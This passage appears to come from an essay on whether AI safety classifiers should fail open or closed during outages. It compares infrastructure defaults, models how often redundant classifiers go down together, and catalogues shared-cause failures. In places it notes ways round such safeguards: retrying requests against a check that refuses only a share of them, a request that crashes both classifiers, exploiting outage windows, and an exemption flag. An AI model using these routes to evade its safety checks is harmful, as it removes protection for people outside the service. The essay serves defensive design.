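Engineers who build general-purpose infrastructure often decide whether a check should fail open or closed based on its purpose. Envoy, an open-source program that routes requests between services, has opposite defaults for two of its filters. Envoy's *External Authorization* describes a filter that checks with a separate service whether a request is permitted. If that service is unavailable, Envoy refuses the request by default. Envoy's *Rate limit* describes a filter that checks whether a sender has made too many requests. If the filter gets an error,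 it lets the request through by default.

By default, Envoy also waits longer for an authorization verdict (200 milliseconds) than for a rate-limit verdict (20 milliseconds), according to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*. A longer wait is worthwhile when a missing verdict means a refusal. Both filters also count the requests they let through because of an error, and AI providers could count unscreened answers in the same way.

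Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of computers, changed one of its defaults from fail-open to fail-closed. Before it accepts a change to one of these groups, it can consult an outside checking service called an admission webhook. If the webhook doesn't respond, Kubernetes accepts the change when the failurePolicy setting is "Ignore" and refuses it when the setting is "Fail". Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default was Ignore in the test version of the interface (v1beta1) and became Fail in the stable version (v1), available since release 1.16. Release 1.22 removed the test version.

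*KEP-492*, a Kubernetes design proposal, explains that the stable version also shortened the default time limit from 30 seconds to 10. If a webhook takes 15 seconds to respond, Kubernetes would wait for it under the old defaults but refuses the change after 10 seconds under the new ones. A team that moved to the stable version without setting either value could start to have changes refused because of a slow check that had always worked.

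A Kubernetes security article (2022) suggests making critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. Software that runs on Kubernetes can also choose its own default. For example, KEDA, a tool that adjusts how much computing power programs get, sets its checks to Ignore (fail open) in version 2.13, according to its guide *Admission Webhooks*.

| Check | What it decides | Default if there is no verdict |
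|---|---|---|
| Envoy authorization | Whether a request is permitted | Refuse |
| Envoy rate limit | Whether a sender has made too many requests | Let through |
| Kubernetes webhook, test version | Whether a change is acceptable | Let through |
| Kubernetes webhook, stable version | Whether a change is acceptable | Refuse |
| KEDA webhook | Whether KEDA's settings are valid | Let through |
| Cloudflare Bot Management | Whether a visitor is a program | Use the old configuration, then let through |

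Envoy's rate-limit filter also has a compromise setting that refuses a fixed percentage of requests, such as half, during an outage. This can protect an overloaded server without cutting everyone off. It would work badly for a weapons classifier, because if half of requests were refused, someone who sent the same request five times would have a 97% chance of getting it through at least once.

### Where the comparison breaks down

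These defaults give some support to setting AI outage defaults by harm severity. They show that one system can fail open on some checks and closed on others without judging individual requests while a check is down.

But engineers have sorted these checks mainly by function, which is a poor guide to how much harm a failure could cause. An authorization check might protect only a cafeteria menu, while a rate limit might stop someone from guessing passwords. A safety classifier doesn't fit well in either group, since it judges what a request is about instead of who sent it or how many they have sent. Whether it should fail closed depends on how much harm it prevents.

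Skipping an authorization check is also more dangerous than skipping most content checks, because often nothing else stops a stranger from opening a private file. The main model will still refuse many harmful requests without its classifier. In this respect, comparing the two makes the case for failing closed look stronger than it is.

The Cloudflare example makes the case for failing open look stronger than it is for AI safety filters, because the two kinds of failure can hurt different people. If Cloudflare's Bot Management lets bots through for two hours, they may copy a shop's prices or buy up its concert tickets, and the shop bears much of the loss. Cloudflare can reasonably judge that its customers would prefer this to having their sites go down. An AI company that lets its safety filter fail open is also deciding for people who aren't its customers and could die in an attack.

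Incident reports are also biased evidence. A service that fails closed for two hours produces a spike of errors, angry customers and a public apology, while one that fails open for as long may go unreported. Prince spends most of the report on the errors and gives the weaker spam detection in November a few lines in a table, noting no critical impact on customers. Engineers who learn from such reports will read much more about the harm of failing closed than of failing open.

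### Adding a second classifier

A provider could try to avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by running two classifiers and using the second whenever the first returns no result. If each is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for one millionth of the time, or about 2.6 seconds in a 30-day month. The choice would then hardly matter, because at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic about 75,000 messages would arrive that month with no working classifier, compared with 75 million if there were only one.

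Some faults stop both classifiers at once, though. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Let p be the share of time each classifier is down, and β the share of that downtime that comes from common causes. The chance that both are down is then approximately:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Both classifiers are down at the same time for about 4 minutes and 21 seconds a month, 100 times as long as it would be if their failures were independent. The value of β here is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

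| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time a month with both classifiers down |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 seconds |
| 1% | 28 seconds |
| 10% | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| 50% | 21 minutes 37 seconds |
| All | 43 minutes 12 seconds |

If 10% of the downtime has a common cause, adding a third classifier exposed to the same causes saves only about two seconds a month. Reducing that share to 1% saves almost four minutes.

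Two classifiers that have a tenth of their failures in common would together be available about 99.99% of the time. Using both instead of one would cut a fail-closed service's downtime from about 86 minutes a month to 47.5. It would also cut the chance of at least one timeout in an agent's task with 42 checks from about 4% to 0.4%.

Downtime that averages four minutes a month can still come as one 43-minute outage every ten months. The people caught in that outage lose as much as they would without redundancy, and an attacker who notices it has just as long to exploit it. Redundancy means the choice between failing open and failing closed matters less often, but the break-even harm is the same with two classifiers as with one.

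### What can stop both classifiers

Shared configuration caused the outages at both Cloudflare and Google Cloud. Cloudflare has redundant data centers in hundreds of cities, but in each outage it sent the same faulty change to all of them within seconds. It now introduces most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Releasing the faulty code gradually did not prevent Google's June outage, because the fault stayed hidden until the blank policy arrived everywhere at once.

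Two classifiers that run the same software can also fail because of the same bug. Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its routing software during its outages. In November, the newer version returned errors, while the older one kept traffic moving but produced false scores. In December, the older version failed and the newer one was unaffected. Two classifiers with different code, updated on different days, would be much less likely to fail together than two copies of the same classifier.

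Identical backups may not protect against failures that depend on the request. The configuration change behind the Gemini outage in February 2026 caused trouble only "for some specific requests", according to Google Cloud (2026). If a request crashes one classifier and the service automatically sends it to an identical backup, it may crash the backup too. An attacker who found such a request could use it to stop both.

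Systems can also fail together because they share hosting. In October 2026, a cable fault cut power to a British data center that serves Google Cloud while its second power line was disconnected for repairs. The building had two controllers for starting its generators, one active and one on standby, but they ran the same logic and read the same sensors. Those sensors detected voltage on the disconnected line, so neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out. Customers had problems for about six hours.

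Work then moved to neighboring data centers, some of which ran short of capacity. A backup classifier could have the same problem. If it has only enough servers for half the traffic, it may be overloaded as soon as it takes over, and it's most likely to take over during a surge.

### What the second classifier costs, and what it leaves

The cost comparison gives a rough limit on what a backup classifier is worth. With the invented inputs for catastrophic harm and ChatGPT's traffic, 43 minutes a month without a classifier costs about $3.8 million, whether the system fails open or closed. A backup that removes nine-tenths of that time saves about $3.4 million a month, or 0.0045 cents on each of 75 billion messages. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce, the backup can add up to about 4.5% to computing costs and still be worth buying. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23%, though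 its later ones add far less. For toxicity, failing open costs only about $15,000 a month, so a second classifier would have to be almost free to be worth buying.

A second classifier with different code needs its own training and testing as well as computing power, and it will make different mistakes. If both check every request and the service blocks anything that either one flags, more harmless requests get refused. If the second runs only when the first is down, its faults may go unnoticed until it is needed. Constantly sending it a small share of ordinary traffic would reveal most of them.

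The provider also needs software to decide when to switch between the two, and that software can break. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post by someone who likes killswitches, points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create failures nobody foresaw. The December outage started when Cloudflare used its killswitch, which was itself a reliability feature.

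A well-separated backup might therefore reduce the time without a verdict from 43 minutes a month to four or five. Most of the remaining minutes would come from shared faults, which tend to affect many customers at once. The provider still has to decide what the service does during those minutes, and write that decision into the code before an outage begins.

A backup classifier doesn't screen traffic that never reaches either classifier. The flag that exempted Anthropic's contractors from its biology classifiers would presumably have exempted them from a second one too. If both classifiers were down for four minutes and 21 seconds a month, the outages would take more than 9,000 years to add up to those eleven months.
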